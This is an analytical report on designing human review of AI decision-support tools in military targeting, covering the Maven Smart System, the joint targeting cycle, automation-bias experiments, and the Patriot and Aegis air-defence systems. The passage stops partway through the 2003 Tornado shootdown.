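# Designing Human Review to Reduce Accidental Engagements in AI-Assisted Military Targeting

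## How a strike is decided and where AI tools enter

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, decide how to attack it and check the result. Before a missile hits a building, intelligence analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers, planners and at least one commander have usually worked on that target on a screen. Armed forces in several countries, including the United States, Israel and Ukraine, now use artificial intelligence (AI) in this work. An AI decision-support system analyses data and gives people identifications, rankings or recommendations, but does not carry out attacks. People remain responsible for approving them.

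The people who approve strikes sometimes approve an attack on the wrong target, such as a school that the staff mistook for a barracks or a patrol from their own side. An accidental engagement is an attack on a person, object or place that the attacker would not have attacked had it known the facts. These mistakes long predate AI, as do most of the remedies, such as a newer photograph, a list of hospitals, or a second opinion from someone who has not heard the first. AI tools change the conditions under which people apply those remedies, because people receive more proposed targets, receive them sooner, and rely on a machine for more of the work behind each one.

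### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented tool of this kind is the American Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to sort drone footage using computer vision. Its main contractor is the data company Palantir. More than 100,000 personnel were using the system by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief credits the system with replacing "six, eight, ten" older ones (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

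*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the fullest public account of the software. According to the explainer, Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar returns, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box. A user can pick one, compare distance, fuel and time to strike for the aircraft or guns that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result in the same interface. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users ask questions in ordinary English, search for patterns across thousands of detections and work through uploaded documents.

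Much of Maven's reputation rests on one comparison. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 Iraq war. The corps did this in exercises, some of which ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. Later papers repeat the figure, but it comes from a single line of research. The comparison measures output against staffing and does not count wrong targets for either cell, and practice ranges have no civilians living next to them.

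Still, the software probably does save time, which could help with accuracy. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, according to CSIS. If software gathers the data, a commander can use the analysts' freed hours for checking, or handle more targets with fewer people.

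### A target planned in advance

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the joint targeting cycle into six phases, from setting the commander's aims to assessing the attack. Deliberate targeting, which is planned in advance, takes a target through all six. It could be used, for example, for a warehouse at the edge of a town that analysts suspect holds artillery shells.

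The cycle begins before anyone looks at the warehouse, when the joint force commander sets objectives, priorities and the criteria for identifying a target, and decides who else may validate one. AI contributes little at this stage. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) judge that useful machine support for these higher-order aims is still mostly an aspiration.

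In the second phase, someone on an intelligence or targeting staff proposes the warehouse as a potential target and opens an electronic folder on it. Analysts then record what the building is, what it does for the enemy, exactly where it stands and which part of it to hit. AI tools have the most to offer here. They can detect lorries in the imagery, link them to intercepted calls and earlier reports, and condense the folder into a paragraph. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders can also use Maven, combined with a language model, to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance.

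The analyst still has to decide what the detections mean. A second person can check a yellow box round a lorry by looking at the image, but a claim about function, such as "this warehouse stores shells", is harder to check. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns that function is often hard to discern because analysts usually cannot observe it directly. They infer it, sometimes with a good deal of speculation. A ranking or a fluent summary can repeat such an inference without the doubt that came with it.

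Next, in target vetting, intelligence agencies check that the information behind the proposal is accurate. An AI tool can lay conflicting reports side by side, but an agency analyst has to judge whether the building has been described correctly. In American practice this check is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander thinks are at high risk of mischaracterisation or may also have a civilian use. They advise against vetting everything because that would strain the agencies and take effort away from the risky cases. This reasoning is sensible, but it means that somebody must already suspect the warehouse is doubtful before it goes to the people best placed to find out. The commander is also not bound by an unfavourable reply.

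Target validation determines whether attacking the warehouse would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the commander's orders on when force is allowed. A board or similar body decides, with advice from a military lawyer. Staff also keep a no-strike list, a register of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Software can help by giving everyone the same current copy. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes air planners working from spreadsheets and slides that become inconsistent between headquarters. If one office moves a building to the no-strike list and another works from last week's file, the result can be civilian deaths or an attack on friendly troops.

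Component commanders (the heads of the land, air and sea forces under the joint commander) and other agencies then nominate validated targets for a given period, and the staff merge the nominations into one prioritised list.

The third phase matches weapons to targets and estimates the harm to civilians. Trained and certified staff normally make that estimate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding a strike on it alone. Accounts differ on how much of the weapon choice AI can handle. According to Klare, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that Maven generates courses of action that include the munitions to use. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, looking at air strikes four months later, thought AI tools were unlikely to match weapons to targets reliably. They would have the software collect information on available bombs, aircraft and crews,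 and leave the matching to experienced planners.

In the fourth phase, the commander approves, rejects or changes the target list. If the likely civilian harm exceeds a set level, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Staff then assign units and issue orders, and software like that used by delivery companies could do much of the scheduling. The standard planning cycle for air strikes takes 72 hours, so three or four days can pass between the commander's guidance and the strike. People can move house in that time, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff want intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns if considerable time has passed since validation.

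In the fifth phase, the unit plans and carries out the attack. Staff should check again that the warehouse still matters and that its recorded position is correct. After a person approves an artillery strike, Maven sends the target data and the order to fire directly to the guns. This eliminates retyping, which can introduce errors, but it also means that a few people who would have read the coordinates along the way no longer do.

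In the last step of the cycle, assessment, analysts estimate the damage, the weapon's performance and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again. According to Klare, Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. The human's job is to ask whether the target was the right one. An analyst who checks only whether a warehouse was destroyed will record a success even if it held furniture rather than shells.

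### A target that appears during the day

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staff find or confirm too late for the planning used in deliberate targeting. The U.S. Air Force cautions that the two differ only in the time available, not in whether the target is moving or fixed. Suppose a drone camera picks up what may be a missile launcher on a road.

American forces work through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the find step, a computer-vision model may flag a vehicle as a possible launcher, and an operator decides whether it deserves attention. In the fix step, the staff point more sensors at the vehicle, establish its exact position and reach positive identification, which is the required degree of certainty that the object is what they think it is and that they may lawfully attack it. Data fusion helps by showing whether radar and radio signals agree with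 the image, but a person still has to declare the identification. If the sensors lose the vehicle behind a row of houses during the track step, the staff normally have to fix it again, because the vehicle that emerges may be a fuel tanker instead of the launcher.

Most of the work that took days in the warehouse case happens in the target step. Operations staff validate the target, check restrictions, choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm and check that no friendly unit is in the way. A commander with the required authority then approves the strike. Maven can rank the available shooters in seconds, but people still validate the target and approve the strike, and the crew or battery that fires still takes a last look. Analysts then make a first assessment of the hit.

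The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold dynamic targets to the same general standard of diligence as planned ones, but accept that staff may know them in less detail. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete nearly the whole sequence by itself, with a much shorter approval process. Planned targets go through the same steps on the day of the strike, as confirmation. Allies do not fully agree on where identification belongs in the sequence. In a reservation to NATO's targeting manual, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Italy tied identification to this late phase for dynamic targets only.

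### Kinds of accidental engagement

It helps to sort accidental engagements by the fact that the attacker had wrong, since different people are in a position to notice each.

| What was wrong | Where staff should catch it in deliberate targeting | Where staff should catch it in dynamic targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the person or object never was what the attacker believed | Target vetting | Positive identification, in the fix step |
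| Status: the description was once true, or the place is protected | Target validation against a current no-strike list, and again before launch | Validation, at the start of the target step |
| Location: the intended target is real, but the weapon goes elsewhere | Measurement of the aiming point during development, and the position check before launch | The fix step, and unbroken tracking |
| Friendly forces: the attacker's own side or its partners are there | Coordination with other units before launch | Clearance of the area in the target step, and a last identification before firing |

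Misidentification is the error people most readily expect from AI. Anna Rosalie Greipl's essay *Deciding with AI Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) gives the example of a tool that looks for threats in the way people walk. It may flag a civilian with a disability as a threat because its training data did not include that person's gait, and a reviewer who also assumes that an unusual gait signals a threat will not notice the error.

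Status is harder to verify, because every image of a site can be accurate while the record of its use is wrong. The school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile hit in February 2026 had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps had apparently never been updated. A validation board relies on the target folder it receives, so if the folder is ten years out of date, the board can apply the law correctly and still approve the strike.

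Location errors can start with a map or a mistyped digit. One such error led NATO to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that a US strike in Somalia in September 2016, before Project Maven existed, killed up to 22 members of friendly forces. Shabibi also examined the early use of AI in American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm.

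The definition excludes attacks in which the commander foresaw civilian deaths. Under the rule of proportionality, a commander may lawfully attack a military objective knowing that civilians nearby will probably die, provided the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. If the shells were in the warehouse and the estimate of deaths next door was correct, the attack was not an accident.

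Whether an engagement was accidental can be disputed. Suppose a commander approves a strike expected to kill two people, and it kills twenty because families had moved into the upper floor. Whether that counts as accidental depends on whether the commander would have gone ahead knowing the true figure, and the only evidence is the commander's own account afterwards. Sometimes the parties disagree even about what the target was. Klare recounts that the White House called everything US forces struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war a legitimate military target, while the *New York Times* and others reported wrecked civilian facilities. A no-strike list will not settle such disputes either. Germany noted in a reservation to the NATO manual that the alliance may list a place for policy reasons, so attacking a listed place is not necessarily unlawful.

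### The legal duty to verify

An accidental engagement is not necessarily unlawful. Its legality depends largely on what the attacker did beforehand to verify the target. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the attacker's duties most fully. Its basic rule, distinction, allows attackers to direct their attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Under Article 50, they must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

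Article 57 comes closest to describing a review. It obliges anyone who plans an attack or decides on it to make every feasible check that the target is a military objective. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not what they thought. States commonly read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances of the moment. That reading excuses a hurried crew from checks it had no time for, but it is a weaker excuse for a headquarters whose software could have fetched last month's imagery in seconds.

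The two presumptions also matter for design, because they operate only if the person deciding knows that there is doubt. A screen that shows "military vehicle" without the model's confidence hides that doubt from the person the law expects to act on it.

Some states, including the United States and Israel, have not joined the protocol and accept only parts of it as customary law, the rules that bind states without a treaty. One contested point is how far the presumptions in case of doubt bind these states. A process built for a coalition must accommodate partners with different obligations.

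None of these rules forbids commanders to use software in their assessments. Blanchard and Bruun find broad agreement that commanders may rely on it, within limits that states have yet to define, and that legal responsibility stays with people. Greipl observes in her Lieber Institute essay that the wording of Article 57 also implies a human decision-maker. She adds that a tool can influence an officer's legal judgement about whether someone is a combatant without labelling that person itself. There is a gap in the safeguards because Article 36 of the protocol requires a legal review of new weapons, but it is unclear how far that covers decision-support software. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that the review should cover such software where it influences how forces use their weapons.

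### When approval becomes routine

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the attack follows unless something intervenes. A decision-support system can make the same mistake, but it leads to an attack only if a person believes it and acts on it, so avoiding a mistaken attack depends heavily on that person's judgment. Blanchard and Bruun treat this need for a person to act as the central difference between the two kinds of system.

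Whether a system is an autonomous weapon can depend on how people use it. The American Patriot air-defence missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun argue that a tool also becomes an autonomous weapon "de facto" if operators approve whatever it recommends, even though each approval is in a person's name. They expect this to be more likely where the software connects directly to weapons and where the organisation has designed its procedures for speed, as reports suggest of Israel's Gospel system in Gaza.

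Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, go further. They conclude from reports of Israeli practice since October 2023 that such tools now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can limit or even exclude human involvement in the legal decisions.

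American commanders answer that people will always make the final decision, which may well be true, but the objection concerns what goes into that decision. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but its figures measure speed and staffing, not rigour. Probasco reports that army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people shared that work and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

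The records of a reviewer who studied the target folder and one who just clicked "approve" differ only when the recommendation was wrong. The way to tell the two apart is therefore to give reviewers wrong recommendations and count how many they approve.

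## How often people follow wrong machine advice

Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how often people follow wrong machine advice, at first in flight simulators. They wanted to know why capable people sometimes follow a machine's advice when a glance at another instrument would have shown the error. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, and an omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting machine advice they should have followed.

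### How an accurate aid makes people check less

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students, half of them with the aid, used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

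Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Aviation Today (2000) said the gap should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, handling 88.7 of the 100 events correctly against 83.7 for the others, because the aid helped them with the ordinary events. Their mistakes were concentrated where the aid failed. In targeting, following a wrong instruction can mean bombing a school, whereas missing an ordinary event usually means a lost opportunity.

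The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that its instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Asking reviewers whether they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to find out whether they check its advice.

People follow wrong machine advice largely because their attention shifts elsewhere. When a machine handles one of a person's several tasks, the person concentrates on the others. Checking the machine takes time and, if the machine is usually right, rarely reveals an error, so the person gradually checks less. In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both poor monitoring and biased decisions to this shift of attention. They found the effects in experts as well as novices, and doubted that practice or instructions alone would prevent them.

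Advice can also replace the search for evidence. An analyst who reads "barracks" on the screen only has to decide whether to object, while one working without a label has to look for signs of how the building is used. The analyst who sees the label may never open the second image, may open it and explain away what it shows, or may look straight at a playground without noticing it. A rule that reviewers must open the image addresses only the first of these errors.

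People can become worse at catching a tool's mistakes as the tool gets better, because they see fewer errors that remind them to check. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) notes that earlier experiments consistently found more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Reviewers who relax as a tool improves could cancel much of the improvement. In a hypothetical example, suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 recommendations, and wary reviewers approve 20 of those 100. If engineers cut the errors to 20 per 1,000, but reviewers relax until they approve 80 percent of them, 16 wrong approvals remain. The tool's errors have fallen by 80 percent, but wrong approvals have fallen by only 20 percent. Reviewers in a targeting cell may relax more than they should because damage assessments may never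 reveal their mistakes.

### Cadets and civilians

In a May 2025 survey by Kahn and colleagues, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had to identify aircraft. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To match the cadets, they chose civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In each round, participants saw an aircraft and decided whether it was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They had 10 seconds in some rounds and 7 in others. After giving a first answer, they received a recommendation in most rounds from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the survey described as either extensively tested or still in testing. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. For their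 main comparison, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because the harder rounds completely hid one of the features, so nobody could have checked the recommendation.

Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of these rounds (20 of 516), and civilians did so in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right. The AI was wrong in about half the rounds, so cadets followed wrong advice about 8 percent of the time they received it (20 of roughly 258 rounds), and civilians about 18 percent (143 of roughly 796).

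Kahn and colleagues also estimated the rates from the wrong-advice rounds alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in it. The estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. These are the relevant figures for how often people follow wrong advice, though the cadet estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

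Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. They conclude that aversion is more common than automation bias, and that what protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. But they counted a rejection whenever the advice was right and the participant did not switch answers, and the totals suggest that this includes people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. If their first answers in the main rounds were about as good, about 200 of their 229 "rejections" came from cadets who already agreed with the AI. The study is decent evidence of how often people follow bad advice, but weak evidence of how often they refuse good advice. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence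 in one's own answer.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Defense One (2026) reported that cadets "can be trained" to be more sceptical of AI. Kahn and colleagues suspect that training helped but say they cannot prove it, because they had no untrained cadets for comparison. The cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited. They were also better at the task to begin with (the civilians got only 52 percent of practice rounds right), so they had less reason to accept a correction. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, which suggests that skill at the task does not fully explain it. ChatGPT was also released between the two surveys.

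Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when advice came from a source described as extensively tested as when it came from one described as still in testing. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a tested source makes sense if the description is true, but it didn't help the cadets in this experiment because the "tested" advice was wrong just as often. An officer who pays attention to test results is more easily misled by a supplier who exaggerates them than an officer who ignores them.

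The task was simple, the participants were students, and no lives depended on the answer. The design could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Perhaps most important, participants had only ten rounds with the AI and its advice was random, so the study could not reproduce the slow decline in checking that comes from long use of an accurate tool. The 8 percent figure may well be too low for an officer who has used a good system every day for six months.

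### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians in that comparison came from a larger survey, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) gave the aircraft task to roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They scored each person's background in AI by combining answers to two quiz questions, exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and AI applications.

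People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. On their account, complete novices are wary of AI, beginners trust it too much, and people with real knowledge can tell when to question it.

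The curve is plausible, but its peak is only five points above the starting level. It also measures switching rather than error, and because the advice was random, a person who switched might have been correcting a mistake. The West Point comparison found no link between AI background and following wrong advice, although its model tested for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curve. The curve still gives some reason to worry that an officer who has just finished a short introduction to AI may be at the most trusting stage.

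Confidence in one's own ability mattered too. People who got every practice round wrong switched answers more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores.

### When there is nothing left to check

The highest rates come from two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants, who were 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online, decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and asked them to treat the task as if lives were at stake.

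In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol that meant either "enemy" or "civilian". They then saw one of the images again without its symbol, and had to recall which symbol it had carried and say how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire. The robot had said at the start that it could make mistakes, but its advice was in fact random, because the researchers had programmed it to disagree half the time whether or not the participant was right.

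The robot contradicted participants at random, and because their first answers were usually right, it was usually wrong when it disagreed. Students still reversed their identification after 58.3 percent of disagreements, and online participants did so after 67.3 percent. Almost nobody changed their mind when the robot agreed. The students' first answers were right in 72.1 percent of rounds, but their accuracy after a disagreement was 53.8 percent. Online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent.

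The robot's humanlike appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants still deferred 65.1 percent of the time to a plain machine that gave its answers in a text box. Participants' own uncertainty had a stronger influence. Students who deferred had been about 49 percent confident in their first answer, compared with 66 percent for those who kept theirs.

The robot also raised people's confidence by about 16 points when it agreed with them, even though its agreement contained no information. If targeting software is guessing, or is working from the same bad photograph as the analyst, an analyst whose hunch matches its label may wrongly feel that two sources support the hunch.

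The gap between 58 or 67 percent and the cadets' 3.9 percent does not show that civilians are many times more gullible than soldiers, because the studies calculated their rates differently. Holbrook and colleagues divided by the rounds in which the robot disagreed, while Kahn and colleagues divided by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right or merely repeated the participant's own answer. Cadets could also compare the aircraft with a guide to its features, whereas participants in the drone task had only a fading memory of a symbol, so deferring to a partner who might have seen better was not foolish. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, but it does show what people tend to do when they cannot check the machine's claim and nobody tells them afterwards whether it was right.

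### Soldiers who disregard the machine

Some experiments with military participants suggest the opposite. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers in Australia to play a gunner protecting a patrol. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. The trainee could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of an image-recognition system, and some of those labels were wrong.

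Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions, though with only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees may have ignored the labels because the briefing warned that labels could be wrong. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students and Holbrook's participants received the same warning and still followed bad advice.

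A better explanation may be that the trainees could see the rifle or the camera for themselves and had nothing else to do. Skitka's students could also see the correct reading, but they were busy with a joystick. Holbrook's participants had time but no evidence to check the advice against. People may therefore follow wrong advice mainly when they cannot check it or have too much else to do, though this is only a reasonable guess because the experiments were very different. If it is right, it is a concern for targeting, where a reviewer may have only a minute to judge what a building is used for.

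The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), describes two experiments with a close replica of a real targeting system. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no sign of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

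This is the best evidence so far that soldiers do not automatically defer to a targeting tool, though Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations. Comparing approval rates by source shows how willing people are to act on a machine's advice, but what matters most for accidents is whether they catch its mistakes. To measure that, researchers have to include recommendations they know to be wrong and count those separately. Likewise, reluctance to approve high-casualty strikes recommended by a machine is harmful aversion only if the strikes were justified, and extra detail that raises approvals is an improvement only when the recommendation is sound.

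People may also follow a human's advice about as often as a machine's. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. When the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes were not errors. But the West Point cadets also switched about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so having a colleague give the first opinion instead of the software might not remove the problem.

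In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on factors including its purpose, its precision, and the degree of human control and oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. But the survey measured the officers' opinions, not whether they would follow wrong advice, and Skitka's students were also sceptical of their aid.

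### Which mistake causes accidents

Many writers on military AI treat over-reliance as the main danger. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute warns of "accept-and-forget thinking", in which a leader accepts a quick answer from the software without checking it. Shereshevsky objects that scholars have repeated this worry so often that it sounds like an established fact, and have overlooked the evidence that people often resist machine advice when the stakes are high.

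Evidence supports both sides, and both tendencies can appear in the same headquarters, even in the same person on different days. How either tendency affects the risk of an accidental engagement depends on what the machine recommended.

| What the tool does | If the reviewer wrongly goes along with it | If the reviewer wrongly disregards it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies something as a target | Forces attack a civilian, a friendly unit or the wrong place | Forces miss a real target, or find it later by other means |
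| Warns that something is civilian, protected or friendly | Forces spare a real target | Forces carry out an attack that the warning should have stopped |
| Gives no warning | Forces attack a protected place that the tool failed to flag | Staff lose time looking for a problem that does not exist |

Refusing a correct nomination can do harm, because a missile launcher that survives may kill people an hour later. But the refusal does not itself cause an attack on the wrong target, whereas accepting a false nomination does. Refusing a correct warning is as dangerous as accepting a false nomination. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes did this in 1988 when they rejected their system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner.

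Aversion to machine advice can also cause accidents indirectly. If a tool identifies vehicles more accurately than tired analysts do, a staff that ignores it will misidentify more vehicles. How much this matters depends on the error rates of the tool and of the people it would replace, under the same conditions.

On present evidence, over-reliance on nominations looks like the larger source of accidental engagements. Tools such as Maven are built to find targets quickly, so most of what a reviewer sees is proposals to attack. The reviewer is often busy and often cannot check the central claim by looking. The case is weaker for soldiers who can see the target themselves, as the Australian trainees could.

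Telling staff to distrust the software would be too crude, because they might then distrust its warnings as well. They need to require more evidence to accept that something is a target than to doubt it. Holbrook's participants already leaned a little in that direction. They were less willing to give up a first judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy", though a robot's random advice still changed many of their minds.

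## Deciding what the tool may do and who must approve

Requiring more evidence to accept a target than to doubt one is a sound rule, but people forget it when they are tired. The designers of a targeting process can build part of the rule into the software by deciding what happens when nobody acts. They have four options at each step.

| What the tool does | Example | If the person is late, unsure or cut off |
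|---|---|---|
| Informs | It marks lorries outside a warehouse | No attack, though staff may overlook the target or a warning about it |
| Recommends | It proposes the warehouse as a target and suggests a weapon | No attack until someone approves |
| Acts unless stopped | It fires at an object it has classed as a missile, while an operator watches | The attack goes ahead |
| Acts alone | It fires, and nobody is in a position to intervene | The attack goes ahead |

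A system that attacks on its own, or attacks unless a person stops it, is an autonomous weapon. Decision-support software can still take smaller steps by itself. It may merge two reports into one object, delete a radar track that looks like clutter, or label a vehicle hostile unless an analyst objects. Everyone who later works on the target starts from these results, so designers need to decide separately for each step, including steps that look clerical, how much the software may do without human approval.

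The choice between requiring approval and letting the tool act unless stopped matters most when people run out of time. Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer who never makes a mistake fails to reach one in ten. If every attack needs approval, the delays block 98 justified attacks and no wrong ones go ahead. If the tool acts unless stopped, all 980 justified attacks go ahead, along with two wrong ones. Whether two wrong attacks are acceptable in exchange for 98 justified ones depends on the target, since most warehouses can still be attacked the next day but incoming missiles must be intercepted before they hit.

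Attacking and holding fire can have different defaults. Software could automatically suspend a planned strike when a new report places a school or a friendly patrol at the site, and leave it suspended until a named person lifts the hold. False alarms would delay some justified strikes, and an enemy who understood the rule might try to trigger it. A delay usually matters little when the target is a building, because it will still be there later.

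### Patriot and Aegis

Air-defence crews have faced this choice for decades because their software can fire by itself. The US Army's Patriot system launches missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles, and the US Navy's Aegis system does similar work from warships. Both are older than today's AI tools, but their crews also have to decide whether to trust a machine's information about something they often cannot see.

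*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compared the two systems mode by mode and found that they work in much the same way. Operators can identify each radar track themselves or let the software do it. The evidence includes the object's speed, position and reply to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Either system can pick out threats and wait for a person to fire, or fire at whatever meets set criteria unless a person halts it.

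An Aegis crew can switch on automatic functions separately. For example, the software can query every aircraft in an area while people still decide whether to fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, recounts that engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a short-lived system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, in crowded airspace where misidentification is far more likely.

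The Army's original guidance told crews not to use automatic mode, but they used it in 1991 against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. Its apparent success persuaded the Army to change its position. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

The Navy preferred human decisions, and several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track even when Aegis could do it for them. A 1991 training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty, but it also said that if time was short and the correct reply did not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." So a crew that makes every decision itself can still have attack as its default, and someone who inspected only the software would not find that default.

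### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards it. The crew sent an IFF query and received no reply. It then fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed against anti-radiation missiles.

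The wrong label came from the classification rules. Programmers had written them broadly enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado matched them when it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

Identification equipment failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the misclassification, but the Tornado's set had a fault that its crew did not know about. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the battery could not check it because nobody had loaded the codes.

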